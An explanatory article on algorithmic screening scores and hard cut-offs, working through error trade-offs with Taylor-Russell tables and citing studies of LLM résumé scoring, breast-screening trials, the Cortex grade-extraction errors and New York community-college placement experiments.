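# Human review in automated screening and the case against hard cut-offs on a single score

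## What does a hard cut-off do, and what are the alternatives?

An organisation screens cases when it has too many to examine in full and must pick the ones that deserve a closer look. Employers and colleges screen applicants, hospitals screen X-rays for signs of cancer, and insurers and public agencies screen claims. Much of this work now begins with a score, a number an algorithm gives a case to predict an outcome or rate a quality. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a model at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, that scores how well the text of a CV matches the text of a job advertisement. Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to take in job applications, says it processed almost one million a day in 2024, though not every client switches on the AI tools (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*,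 The Spokesman-Review).

The simplest way to use a score is to set a hard cut-off, a fixed score that alone determines whether a case goes on, with no review of those below it. An employer uses one if it rejects every applicant who scores below 70 out of 100 without opening their files. The rule is cheap and fast, and it treats applicants with the same score alike. Critics object that scores are sometimes wrong and that nobody is in a position to notice. They propose treating the score as one input among several and having people review cases. Whether that reduces error depends on what replaces the cut-off and on which errors the organisation most wants to avoid.

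### Two kinds of error, and a worked example

A missed case is one that screening should have let through but didn't, such as a qualified applicant whom the software rejects. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives and senior personnel managers believed their systems were unintentionally filtering out qualified candidates. This figure measures respondents' beliefs, not how many qualified candidates each system rejected.

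A false alarm is a case that screening passed on and should not have, such as a healthy woman called back after a mammogram. The base rate is the share of all cases that truly should be passed on, and it can be tiny. In the first 80,033 women of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, readers found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the standard method and 6.1 with AI support, while 1.5% of women in both groups had a false alarm, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. (The true base rate is somewhat higher, since screening does not find every cancer.)

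Hiring usually has a higher base rate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 of them are qualified, and the employer can take 200 forward. The employer ranks the applicants by a score with a validity of 0.5 and sets the cut-off so that exactly 200 clear it. Validity is the correlation between a score and the outcome it is meant to predict, in this case how well people later do the job. It is 0 if the score is unrelated to that outcome and 1 if it predicts it perfectly.

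| | Goes on | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 88 | 112 (missed cases) | 200 |
| Not qualified | 112 (false alarms) | 688 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The figures come from tables that two researchers at the Western Electric Company worked out before the war. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, drew one line through the applicants' test scores and another through their quality as employees, and calculated how many people fall on each side of both. The calculation treats score and quality as two bell-shaped distributions with a known correlation. The share of qualified people among those who go on is then

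P(above both lines) ÷ P(above the score line) = 0.088 ÷ 0.20 = 0.44.

The software package personnelSelectionUtility does the same calculations, and its documentation, *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, warns users to treat the bell curve as a modelling assumption. The figure of 88 is therefore better read as "about 88".

A lottery would pass 40 of the 200 qualified applicants, this cut-off passes 88, and a perfect score would pass all 200. The cut-off more than doubles what chance would achieve but still rejects over half of the qualified, because a validity of 0.5 leaves most of the variation in people's quality unexplained. Taylor and Russell were in fact arguing against pessimism about such tests. The usual yardstick of their day rated a test with this validity at 13% of a perfect one, which they thought was too low. Any alternative to this cut-off, including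 human review, therefore has to beat 88, not just the lottery's 40.

A validity of 0.5 is also generous for a single measure. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. For cognitive ability tests it lists 0.31, as well as a later estimate of 0.23. The cut-off in the example would pass about 76 qualified applicants at a validity of 0.40, and only about 56 at 0.20.

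The employer can move the cut-off, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. If only the top 100 go on, Taylor and Russell's tables give about 52 qualified people among them, which means about 48 false alarms and 148 missed cases. If 400 go on, missed cases fall to about 60 and false alarms rise to about 260. The employer can't tell from the scores alone which cut-off is better. James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* describes setting a pass mark as an evaluative decision that measurement can assist.

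Some qualified applicants are missed because there are too few places. In one example from personnelSelectionUtility's documentation, half of all applicants are qualified, there is room for a fifth of them all, and the score's validity is 0.35. Per 1,000 applicants, this gives 361 missed cases, of which 300 would remain even with a perfect score, because 500 qualified people are competing for 200 places. Review cannot recover those 300. The running example has 200 qualified applicants and 200 places, so every missed case corresponds to a false alarm that took the place. A reviewer who adds a qualified applicant must also remove someone, which improves the result only if the person removed is unqualified.

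### Reliability and calibration

A score can be unreliable as well as invalid. Reliability, measured from 0 to 1, is how consistent a score stays when the same case is measured again. An unchanged résumé that gets 82 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday suggests low reliability. A score that varies this much cannot predict much, and near a hard cut-off the variation determines who passes. Webster describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial tools that predict personality, in which results shifted substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format.

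Language models have a related weakness, in that a resume's presentation can affect its score. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's resume in five ways without changing the facts: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the garbled text that document conversion can produce. The best of six small open models gave the stronger of two candidates the higher score in 78% of pairs, but its verdict on a pair changed in 29.6% of comparisons when only the presentation changed. Some of these changes may have corrected an earlier mistake, and larger commercial systems may be more consistent. Still, 29.6% is a high rate for a score that might be used to reject applicants before anyone reads their resumes.

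A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of 100 insurance claims it rates as 30% likely to be fraudulent, about 30 should prove to be. Good calibration does not make a score useful for selection. A model that gave each of the 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of being qualified would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish between any of them.

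Outsiders cannot fill in the four cells of the table for many of the language models that employers now use. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that few studies have measured the validity of these models' decisions, partly because researchers lack a large set of résumés that have a known true ranking and were not in the models' training data.

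### Four roles for a score

Under a hard cut-off, the score alone is enough to reject a case. The score can instead be used to decide how much human attention a case gets, to provide a second assessment alongside a person's, or to advise the person who decides. The phrase "human in the loop", meaning roughly that a person takes part in an automated decision, can be applied to all four uses. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful test based on what happens if the person does nothing. They count the person as "in" the loop if no decision would be made, and "on" the loop if the system decides by default and the person can only stop or change the result.

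In the running example, the gate rejects 800 applicants without anyone reviewing the decision, while the other 200 may go on to long and careful interviews. The employer can truthfully say that people make every hire. But all 112 missed cases are among the 800, and the only person involved in those rejections is whoever chose the cut-off.

A lawsuit against Workday depends partly on whether its software works like this. *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, in The National Law Review, recounts that Derek Mobley applied for dozens of jobs through the software and says rejections sometimes came within hours or minutes, which suggests to him that the software made the decision. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The suit's claims remain unproven. Both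 descriptions could fit the same product, because a tool that only ranks applicants acts as a cut-off when an employer stops reading partway down the list.

The MASAI trial used its score as a sorter. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram where the trial ran. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how the trial instead sent examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those scoring 10 to two. The score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, but the first always did, so software alone cleared no one. Other sorters could clear the lowest-scoring examinations with no reader, which would make the score a gate for those cases and a sorter for the rest.

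Software used as a second reader assesses each case alongside a person. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish breast-screening study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists in one arrangement and joined both as a third reader in another. When AI was the third reader, the radiologists did not see its result, so theirs was an independent reading (a human assessment made before the reviewer sees the score or another reviewer's verdict). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that an examination above a preset risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The score alone could not trigger a recall. With a second reader, then, the rule for handling disagreement matters more than the presence of a person. If one flag is enough to send a case on, missed cases fall and false alarms rise. Requiring both readers to agree has the opposite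 effect.

Advice leaves the decision formally with a person. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends that, for now, radiologists treat AI findings as advice, which they may accept or overrule without explaining why in the report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Jobindex's recruiters have similar freedom. They see a list of the best-matching candidates when they open a job, but can skip it and search the database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. They are in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since no candidate gets a message until a recruiter picks them. But recruiters view only about 106 CVs per job on average, and seeing the list before they search may well influence which ones they view.

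Real systems mix these roles. MASAI's software used the same score to sort the examinations and then to give the radiologists decision support.

### Why "human in the loop" says little about who decides

The phrase covers both a recruiter who reads every file and, in Baum and Laux's example, a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, so an applicant can't tell from it which of the two handled the application. Baum and Laux's stricter definition doesn't settle how much the person contributes either, because it counts a mandatory sign-off as being in the loop however routine it is. Someone who approves 300 rejections in a morning would qualify. They also point out that two people with the same formal power can reach a view differently. A reviewer who forms a judgement before looking at the score gives an independent check, but one who sees the case through the score from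 the start does not.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase does active harm. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing", and their complaint is that vendors and commentators mention a human to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. They would rather ask who is involved, what that person can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. Those questions do separate the four roles, and they are factual ones that an organisation can answer about its own process. (Statutes have their own tests of human involvement, which need not match any of this.)

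### Three claims in one

The claim that avoiding a hard cut-off reduces error is really three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

One argument against a hard cut-off on a single score is that more information helps. The employer in the example could ask all 1,000 applicants for a sample of work and add the result to the score by a fixed formula, which is known as mechanical combination. This might well catch some of the 112 missed cases. It meets the objection to relying on a single score but not the objection to hard cut-offs, because it involves no human judgement about individual applicants and there is still a line below which nobody reviews them.

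Another argument is that human judgement helps. A recruiter looks at the same files and scores, with no new information, and may override the score by departing from the decision it supports. This reduces error only if the overrides are right more often than the score was in those cases, which is not safe to assume. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and better than either alone when it was not.

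Another proposal is selective review. The employer might use the score alone to decide the clear cases and send a recruiter only the applicants ranked from 150th to 250th. This is partly meant to save the recruiter time. About one in seven of the 800 rejected applicants is qualified, so a recruiter who read all their files would read about seven for each qualified applicant, and would still have to recognise that applicant as qualified. Selective review helps if the employer can identify the cases where a person is likely to do better than the score.

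Any of these can be true while the others are false. A work sample may improve decisions when a formula weighs it, even if recruiters weigh it badly. Recruiters may do worse than the score across all 1,000 applicants but better on the few whose careers the software cannot parse. In that case, having them review only those few would improve decisions, though having them review everyone would make decisions worse. Recruiters may also judge well but spend their time on the wrong files.

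Organisations tend to change several parts of their screening process at once, which makes the results hard to interpret. An employer that drops its cut-off and interviews every applicant adds both information (the interview) and human judgement (the interviewer's verdict). If it then hires better people and wants to know which change was responsible, it could have interviewers rate each answer, combine the ratings with the score in a formula, and check whether the formula or the interviewers' verdicts better predicted who would be a good employee.

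## Why does a cut-off on one score get cases wrong?

The cut-off in the running example rejects 112 of 200 qualified applicants. Some had a bad day, some have strengths that the score doesn't measure, and some have files that the software misread. These problems need different remedies, because scoring people twice helps those who had a bad day but doesn't correct a misread file.

### Measurement noise

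Someone who sits two versions of the same test on consecutive days rarely gets the same mark twice. Psychologists imagine the person taking the test a great many times and call the average result the true score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between one result and that average:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out all applicants' scores are. With an SD of 10 and a high reliability of 0.90, the standard error is 10 × √0.10, or about 3.2 points.

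Suppose the cut-off is 70 and an applicant's true score is 73. She fails if noise lowers her score by more than 3 points, which happens about 17% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. An applicant whose true score is 67 has the same chance of passing. Someone with a true score of 80 fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error grows to 5.5 points, and the chance of failing rises to 29% for the applicant at 73 and 3% for the one at 80.

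Noise therefore causes most of its wrong decisions near the cut-off, where many applicants score. If the employer scored the same 1,000 applicants twice with a reliability of 0.90 and took the top 200 each time, the two lists would share about 150 names. Most employers score applicants only once, so they never see this disagreement. A small difference in score is also weak evidence of a real difference between applicants. An applicant who scored 70 has about a 58% chance of having a higher true score than one who scored 69.

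### Limited validity

Noise accounts for surprisingly few of the 112 missed cases, though, and the derivation of the running example shows why.

Put score and quality on the same scale, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top fifth of a bell curve begins at 0.84, so an applicant goes on with a score above 0.84 and counts as qualified with a quality above 0.84. A correlation of 0.5 between the two means that

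quality = 0.5 × score + 0.87 × everything else

"Everything else" is a second bell curve, unrelated to the score, and 0.87 is √(1 − 0.5²), the weight that keeps the standard deviation of quality at 1. An applicant with a given score is qualified if everything else carries them past 0.84. The probability of that is

P(qualified, given the score) = Φ((0.5 × score − 0.84) ÷ 0.87)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For an applicant with an average score the formula gives 17%. For one exactly on the line it gives 31%, and for one with an outstanding score of 2 it gives 57%. Averaging over everyone above the line gives 0.436, which Taylor and Russell's tables round to 0.44, and 44% of 200 is 88. (Without the rounding the answer is 87.)

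The same calculation for other validities, rounded in the same way, gives:

| Validity of the score | Qualified applicants who go on | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 40 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 144 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 112 |
| 0.7 | 112 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

Even at 0.9, far above the 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues report for structured interviews, the cut-off misses a quarter of the qualified.

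A validity of 0.5 already includes the effect of noise. If the score has a reliability of 0.90, removing all of its noise would raise its validity to 0.50 ÷ √0.90, or 0.53, and add about three qualified applicants to the 88. Nearly all the other qualified applicants below the line are there because even a noise-free score is only loosely related to how well people do the job, so retesting would be a poor use of money here.

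The formula also gives applicants just above and just below the cut-off nearly the same chance of being qualified, about 31%. The employer interviews the applicant just above it but never opens the file of the one just below.

### Wrong inputs and blind spots

Random error rarely pushes an applicant who is well above the cut-off below it, but a wrong input can. If software reads an honours grade as a bare pass, even a high score may drop a long way. The software may well repeat the mistake if it is run again, so high reliability does not rule out this kind of error.

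Something close to this happened in American medicine in the autumn of 2025. Some residency programmes, which train new doctors as specialists in hospitals, review applications in software called Cortex, made by Thalamus. Cortex extracts the grades for core clerkships (supervised rotations in fields such as surgery and paediatrics) from each applicant's transcript and shows how each grade compares with those of other students at the same school. The comparison helps because grading varies widely between schools. Joshi, Choi and Terhune, in *The Discouraging Inadequacy of Clerkship Grades to Evaluate Medical Students*, cite an analysis of 86 medical schools in which the share of students who got "honors" in surgery ranged from 5% at one school to 67% at another. A raw grade means little without that context, so a percentile is more useful, provided the grade it is based on is right.

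Soon after the season opened on 24 September, programmes and schools reported that some extracted grades were wrong. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), dated 6 October, acknowledged a small number of such reports. Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) put the number at 10, out of more than 4,000 customer inquiries. The company attributed the errors to text recognition failures on poor or misaligned scans, and said Cortex was now more than 99.3% accurate.

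Neither the 10 complaints nor the 99.3% accuracy figure shows the error rate that applicants faced when the season opened. Applicants couldn't see the extracted grades, so it was hard for them to complain about errors. Thalamus promised them a portal for the following season. The 99.3% describes the tool after the company had repaired it, and the update gives no figure for the weeks before. Even at 99.3% accuracy, up to 5% of applicants with seven clerkship grades would have at least one wrong, if the rate is per grade and errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in the worst scans, which would mean fewer applicants with more errors each.

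Thalamus also insisted that "AI hallucination" was not the cause. But its *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) explains that a large language model recognizes the text on scanned transcripts, and a language model then picks out the courses and grades. This does not prove that a model invented a grade, but a reviewer who sees a wrong grade on the screen cannot tell whether it was invented or misread, and the applicant is no better off either way.

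Thalamus replied that programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants on the grades, and that the grades did not feed into any scoring. The original transcript was available in the same software, and Cortex displayed a link to it when it could not read a grade. In every case Thalamus investigated, the company said, reviewers had found the correct grade in the official documents. It knew of no interview decision that the errors had changed, and said only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by then. The Association of American Medical Colleges, whose application service supplies the files, also states on its website that Thalamus does not use AI to score or reject applicants.

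If all this is right, Cortex was never a hard cut-off, and its safeguard was a reviewer who opened the transcript. It is unclear how often reviewers did so, since the investigated cases are only those that somebody noticed. A programme that had copied the extracted grades into a spreadsheet and applied a cut-off would not have had this safeguard.

Other errors arise because a relevant fact never reaches the score. Labor Days, an employment-law column, retells a WIRED report about a medical student whose record listed a leave of absence for "personal reasons". He had been in treatment for a life-threatening illness. After a run of rejections, he suspected that an algorithm had marked him down, so he built his own version from Thalamus's patents and found that it strongly favoured medically specific wording. Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked him, and his reconstruction can't show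 what the real software did. But no score computed from that file could have taken the illness into account, and neither could a human reader who had only the file and didn't ask about the leave.

### Language models as scorers

Using a language model to score résumés introduces further errors. The score can change with the résumé's presentation, as Chen and Xiao found, and with who or what wrote it.

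Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was widely used. They had seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produce new versions of each, and then had models judge their own versions against the human originals and against other models' versions. After controlling for content quality, they still found a strong bias against the human-written résumés, between 67% and 82% on their measure for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own résumés. An initial 20% chance would therefore rise to between 25% and 32%. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

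At least part of this effect could be a tendency to rate machine-polished prose highly, whichever model polished it, rather than "self-preference". DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions over those of some rivals, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own work over other models'. An employer couldn't get rid of a general tendency like this by switching models. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and letting it vote alongside smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. These cut the bias against human writing by between 17% and 63%, which is useful but leaves a good deal of it in place. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more or less biased.

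A bias like this doesn't average out over repeated scorings. An applicant who writes her own résumé loses the same few points each time, so checking the scores for consistency wouldn't reveal the bias.

Models that compare candidates side by side have a different weakness, which is that adding an inferior candidate can change how they choose between the others. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play a recruiter and choose between two evenly matched people. In one of their six jobs, a nursing post, one candidate had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had six and three. They then added a third candidate with two years and five. This candidate was worse than the first on both counts and so shouldn't have affected the choice between the other two, but the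 first candidate's chances went up. The effect appeared in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. In the sixth, mechanical engineer, it appeared with GPT-4 once the researchers gave the inferior candidate the same degree as the candidate whose chances they were testing. Warning the models about the effect didn't remove it.

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this effect by sending in a second, slightly worse CV under another name. This would work only on a model that evaluates several candidates together, not on one that scores each CV separately. Psychologists first documented the effect in people, including people making hiring decisions, so a human reviewer given the same three files might well be influenced in the same way.

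The model's answers in the experiment also depended heavily on the order in which the candidates appeared. The researchers therefore ran all six possible orders, and for GPT-4 they collected 100 answers for each order at a setting that lets the answers vary. They report the share of those 600 answers that went to each candidate, but an employer who asks once gets only one answer. Three candidates can appear in only six orders, but ten can appear in more than 3.6 million, which is too many to run. An employer can also turn the randomness down until the model gives nearly the same answer every time. This makes the tool look reliable but doesn't improve the answer, which may still depend on the order of the files.

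### One scorer, many employers

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, which helps as long as the second employer makes different mistakes. If both use the same screening software, the second may wrongly reject the applicant too.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones. It appears to be common. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a count in which more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company runs the same system with the same criteria, so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere.

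In the running example, if ten employers use the same score and the same cut-off, the same 112 of the 200 qualified applicants fail at all ten. If the employers instead used different scores, each with a validity of 0.5 and with unrelated errors, a qualified applicant would fail at all ten with probability 0.56¹⁰, or 0.3%, which is less than one person out of the 200. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, but with a shared score the errors affect fewer people, and applying to another employer cannot correct them. Real scores are between these two cases, since different tools draw on much the same information.

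Evidence from real hiring systems is recent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analyses applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for many employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. This happened partly because 42 of the vendor's models screened for more than one company, so a rejection by one of them applied at every company that used it. But some applicants were also rejected everywhere when the models were different. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. For most applicants, this means sending more applications rather than being permanently excluded.

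*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each both rank Ana first and Ben second. The first firm hires Ana, and the second finds her gone and hires Ben, so he gets a job despite ranking below her. The number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs, and a shared algorithm changes only which people are left out. The paper grants that this could still matter, especially if those people come disproportionately from one race or gender, and that searches may fail when firms all pursue the same candidates.

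The argument is sound for firms that work down a list until they have filled their posts, but it is much weaker when firms use a fixed pass mark. If both firms reject everyone below 70 and Ben has 68, Ana's departure doesn't help him, and the second firm may leave its post empty. The objection to monoculture is therefore strongest where employers use hard cut-offs.

Human screening doesn't guarantee varied decisions either. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that even without software, hiring managers who share social biases will mistakenly reject similar people.

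### The case for a single line

Despite these sources of error, there is a good argument that no rule does better than a cut-off when the score is all the employer has.

Take a well-calibrated score that gives each case a probability *p* that it should go on. Let *M* be the cost of a missed case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting the case costs *p* × *M* on average, and passing it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Passing is the cheaper choice whenever

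*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

That is a single threshold, and its position depends only on how bad each error is relative to the other. It is 50% if both errors are equally bad, and 2% if missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Being unsure about individual cases doesn't weaken the argument, because *p* already expresses that uncertainty.

When places are limited, the employer should fill them in order of probability, highest first. Any other selection passes someone with a lower probability while rejecting someone with a higher one, and swapping the two would improve it. The last person accepted and the first person rejected will usually be almost indistinguishable. It is fair to call the line between them arbitrary, but the same objection applies to any way of choosing 200 people from 1,000, including a panel of thoughtful recruiters.

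The formula also shows how the employer weighs the two kinds of error. In the running example, the last applicant to go on has a 31% chance of being qualified. An employer who accepts this is treating the rejection of a qualified applicant as about 2.2 times as bad as sending on an unqualified one. If it thought the two errors equally bad, it should send on only the 46 or so applicants whose chance exceeds 50% and leave the other places empty. Some complaints about cut-offs are really that somebody chose this ratio badly or never thought about it, and moving the cut-off would fix that.

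Now suppose that a recruiter who sees only the same scores replaces 20 applicants just above the line with 20 who have average scores. Each applicant added has a 17% chance of being qualified, compared with 31% for each one removed, so the employer can expect to end up with about three fewer qualified people.

The argument rests on two assumptions, that the probabilities are accurate and that the employer knows nothing else about the case. Limited validity and ordinary noise violate neither, since a weak score can still be perfectly calibrated. A misread transcript violates both, because the applicant's probability is wrong and someone could find the correct grade by opening the document. A similar problem arises if the scorer marks down human-written résumés. Its scores can be accurate on average but too low for everyone who wrote their own, and an employer who knew which applicants did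 so could correct for it. Monoculture is a different problem. Each employer may have set the best cut-off for itself, but the harm of rejecting the same people everywhere falls mainly on those people.

An alternative to the cut-off can reduce one employer's errors only if it uses information that the score leaves out, such as a second measure or the contents of the file, or sends people to the cases where they are likely to find such information. A recruiter may find it by reading the transcript, but not by looking again at a score of 69 and wondering whether it feels like a 70.

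## Does adding more measures reduce error?

The simplest way to get information that a score leaves out is to collect a second measure and combine the two with a formula. Any change in the number of errors then comes from the added information alone. A recruiter could combine the same two numbers by judgment, but Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* that predictions made this way are consistently less valid than a formula's.

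### What a second measure is worth

Suppose the employer in the running example also gives all 1,000 applicants a job knowledge test with a validity of 0.4. Applicants who do well on the test also tend to get higher scores from the software, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. If the formula weights the two measures to predict quality as well as possible, the validity of the combination is

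R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the validities of the two measures and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Here that is √[(0.25 + 0.16 − 0.12) ÷ 0.91], or about 0.56. The number of qualified applicants who go on rises from about 88 to about 95 of the 200, so the employer has tested 1,000 people to find seven more. It still misses 105.

The gain depends heavily on how much the measures overlap. If the two were uncorrelated, the combined validity would be 0.64 and about 105 qualified applicants would advance. If they correlated at 0.8, the test would add nothing, because the first score would already contain all the test's information about quality. Two scores computed from the same résumé may well be closer to the second case.

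Equal weights do almost as well here as the best formula, which gives the first score about one and a half times the weight of the test. But if the second measure is weak, with a validity of 0.2, equal weights give the combination a validity of 0.43, and only about 80 qualified applicants go on, fewer than with the first score alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) finds this problem both when employers weight measures equally and when they apply them as successive hurdles.

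### One total or several lines

In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. Many employers instead set a separate cut-off for each measure. The table compares the rules when each advances 200 of the 1,000 applicants, with the original validities of 0.5 and 0.4.

| Rule | Qualified applicants who go on (about) |
|---|---|
| First score alone | 88 |
| Weighted sum of both measures | 95 |
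| Above a line on both measures | 89 |
| Above a line on either measure | 88 |

Separate cut-offs waste nearly all of the new information. For 200 people to pass both, the employer has to set each cut-off low enough for about 39% of applicants to pass. An applicant who scores 0.3 standard deviations above average on both measures then advances with a 22% chance of being qualified. An applicant who scores 1.5 above average on the first measure and 0.2 above on the second does not advance, despite a 42% chance. Making the first cut-off stricter and the second looser raises the total only to about 90.

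A separate cut-off on a measure makes sense when nothing can compensate for lacking what it measures, such as a driving licence for a bus driver. It can also save money when the second measure is too expensive to give everyone, but each stage rejects some good applicants.

### The New York trial

All this assumes that the employer knows how valid each measure is and that the bell curves fit the data. A large experiment in American colleges tested what happens when institutions add measures in practice.

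Community colleges in the United States generally admit anyone who has finished high school, but many use a placement test to decide who may start college-level mathematics and English. Students below the cut-off first take remedial courses, which cost tuition and don't count towards a degree. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, followed 12,796 students who entered seven colleges of the State University of New York between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017. The trial randomly assigned about half to placement by their college's existing rule, usually a cut-off on the ACCUPLACER test, and the rest to placement by an algorithm that also used school grades and other measures. What Works Clearinghouse's *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2021), a review for the US Department of Education, gives the trial its top rating for design.

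Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024), in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, explain how the algorithm worked. For each college and subject they fitted a weighted sum to the records of earlier students:

predicted chance of a C or better = constant + a × school grades + b × test scores + c × other facts

The other facts included the number of years since a student left school and whether they had a standard diploma or an equivalency certificate. Some colleges added class rank or state exam results, and one college's algorithm left out test scores. The researchers used a plain sum partly because the colleges' placement software could not run anything more complex.

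Test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in mathematics. School grades explained roughly another 10% in each. The square roots of these shares are correlations like those in the running example. Adding grades raises the correlation from below 0.1 to about 0.3 in English and from about 0.3 to 0.45 in mathematics. The test may be somewhat better than this suggests, because the records covered only students who had gone straight into college-level courses, most of whom had done well on it.

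Teaching staff then chose the lowest predicted chance of success they would accept. These cut-offs ranged from 45% to 67% in English and from 26% to 73% in mathematics. The researchers gave each college a spreadsheet that projected how many students each cut-off would let in and how many of those would pass. In a made-up example, the old English rule let in 40% of students, of whom 60% passed. An algorithm with a cut-off of 45% would let in 75%, with the same pass rate. Staff generally chose cut-offs that kept pass rates unchanged, and so let more students in. The software then placed each student without a reviewer.

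The table gives the results for everyone who took a placement test in the subject. "Passed" means a C or better in a college-level course.

| | Mathematics: test alone | Mathematics: algorithm | English: test alone | English: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in a college-level course | 36.9% | 43.4% | 46.2% | 79.9% |
| Passed by the end of term 1 | 14.9% | 16.7% | 28.1% | 34.7% |
| Passed by the end of term 9 | 39.3% | 40.5% | 50.6% | 52.7% |

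Nine terms are four and a half years, long enough for many students who began in remedial courses to catch up. In English, the algorithm's lead shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.1 but never disappeared. In mathematics, the difference after the first term was small enough to be due to chance. Over the whole period, the algorithm had no detectable effect on how many students earned a qualification or transferred to a four-year college.

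These averages include the 73% of mathematics students and 49% of English students who would have had the same placement under either system. The researchers had both results for every student, so they could identify those whose placements differed. In mathematics, the algorithm would have moved 16% of students up to a college-level course and 10% down to a remedial one. In English, it would have moved 44% up and 7% down. Within each of these groups, the placement a student actually received was random.

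| Group | Took a college-level course by term 9: test alone | Took one by term 9: algorithm | Change in share who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up, mathematics | 54% | 69% | +8 points |
| Moved up, English | 64% | 78% | +7 points |
| Moved down, mathematics | 78% | 62% | −5 points |
| Moved down, English | 83% | 71% | −7 points |

Students the algorithm moved up in either subject earned about three more college credits than similar students the test had kept in remedial courses. Those the algorithm moved down in English earned about four fewer.

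### The Minnesota and Wisconsin trial

*Increasing Gatekeeper Course Completion* (Cullinan and Biedzio, 2021) tested simpler rules on 17,203 students at four colleges in Minnesota and one in Wisconsin. At Century College in Minnesota, for example, a student who fell short on the test could still start college-level work with a school grade average of at least 3.0 or a middling score on a motivation questionnaire. The extra measures could raise a student's placement but not lower it, and they raised it for about 15% of students. After three semesters, those students were 16 percentage points more likely to have completed college-level English, and 11 points more likely to have completed mathematics, than similar students placed by the test.

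In *Lessons From Two Experimental Studies of Multiple Measures Assessment*, Cullinan and Kopko (2022) compare the two trials and conclude that the simple rules worked as well as the weighted algorithm and cost less. School grades were by far the best predictor in both trials. The motivation scores improved the predictions very little, if at all.

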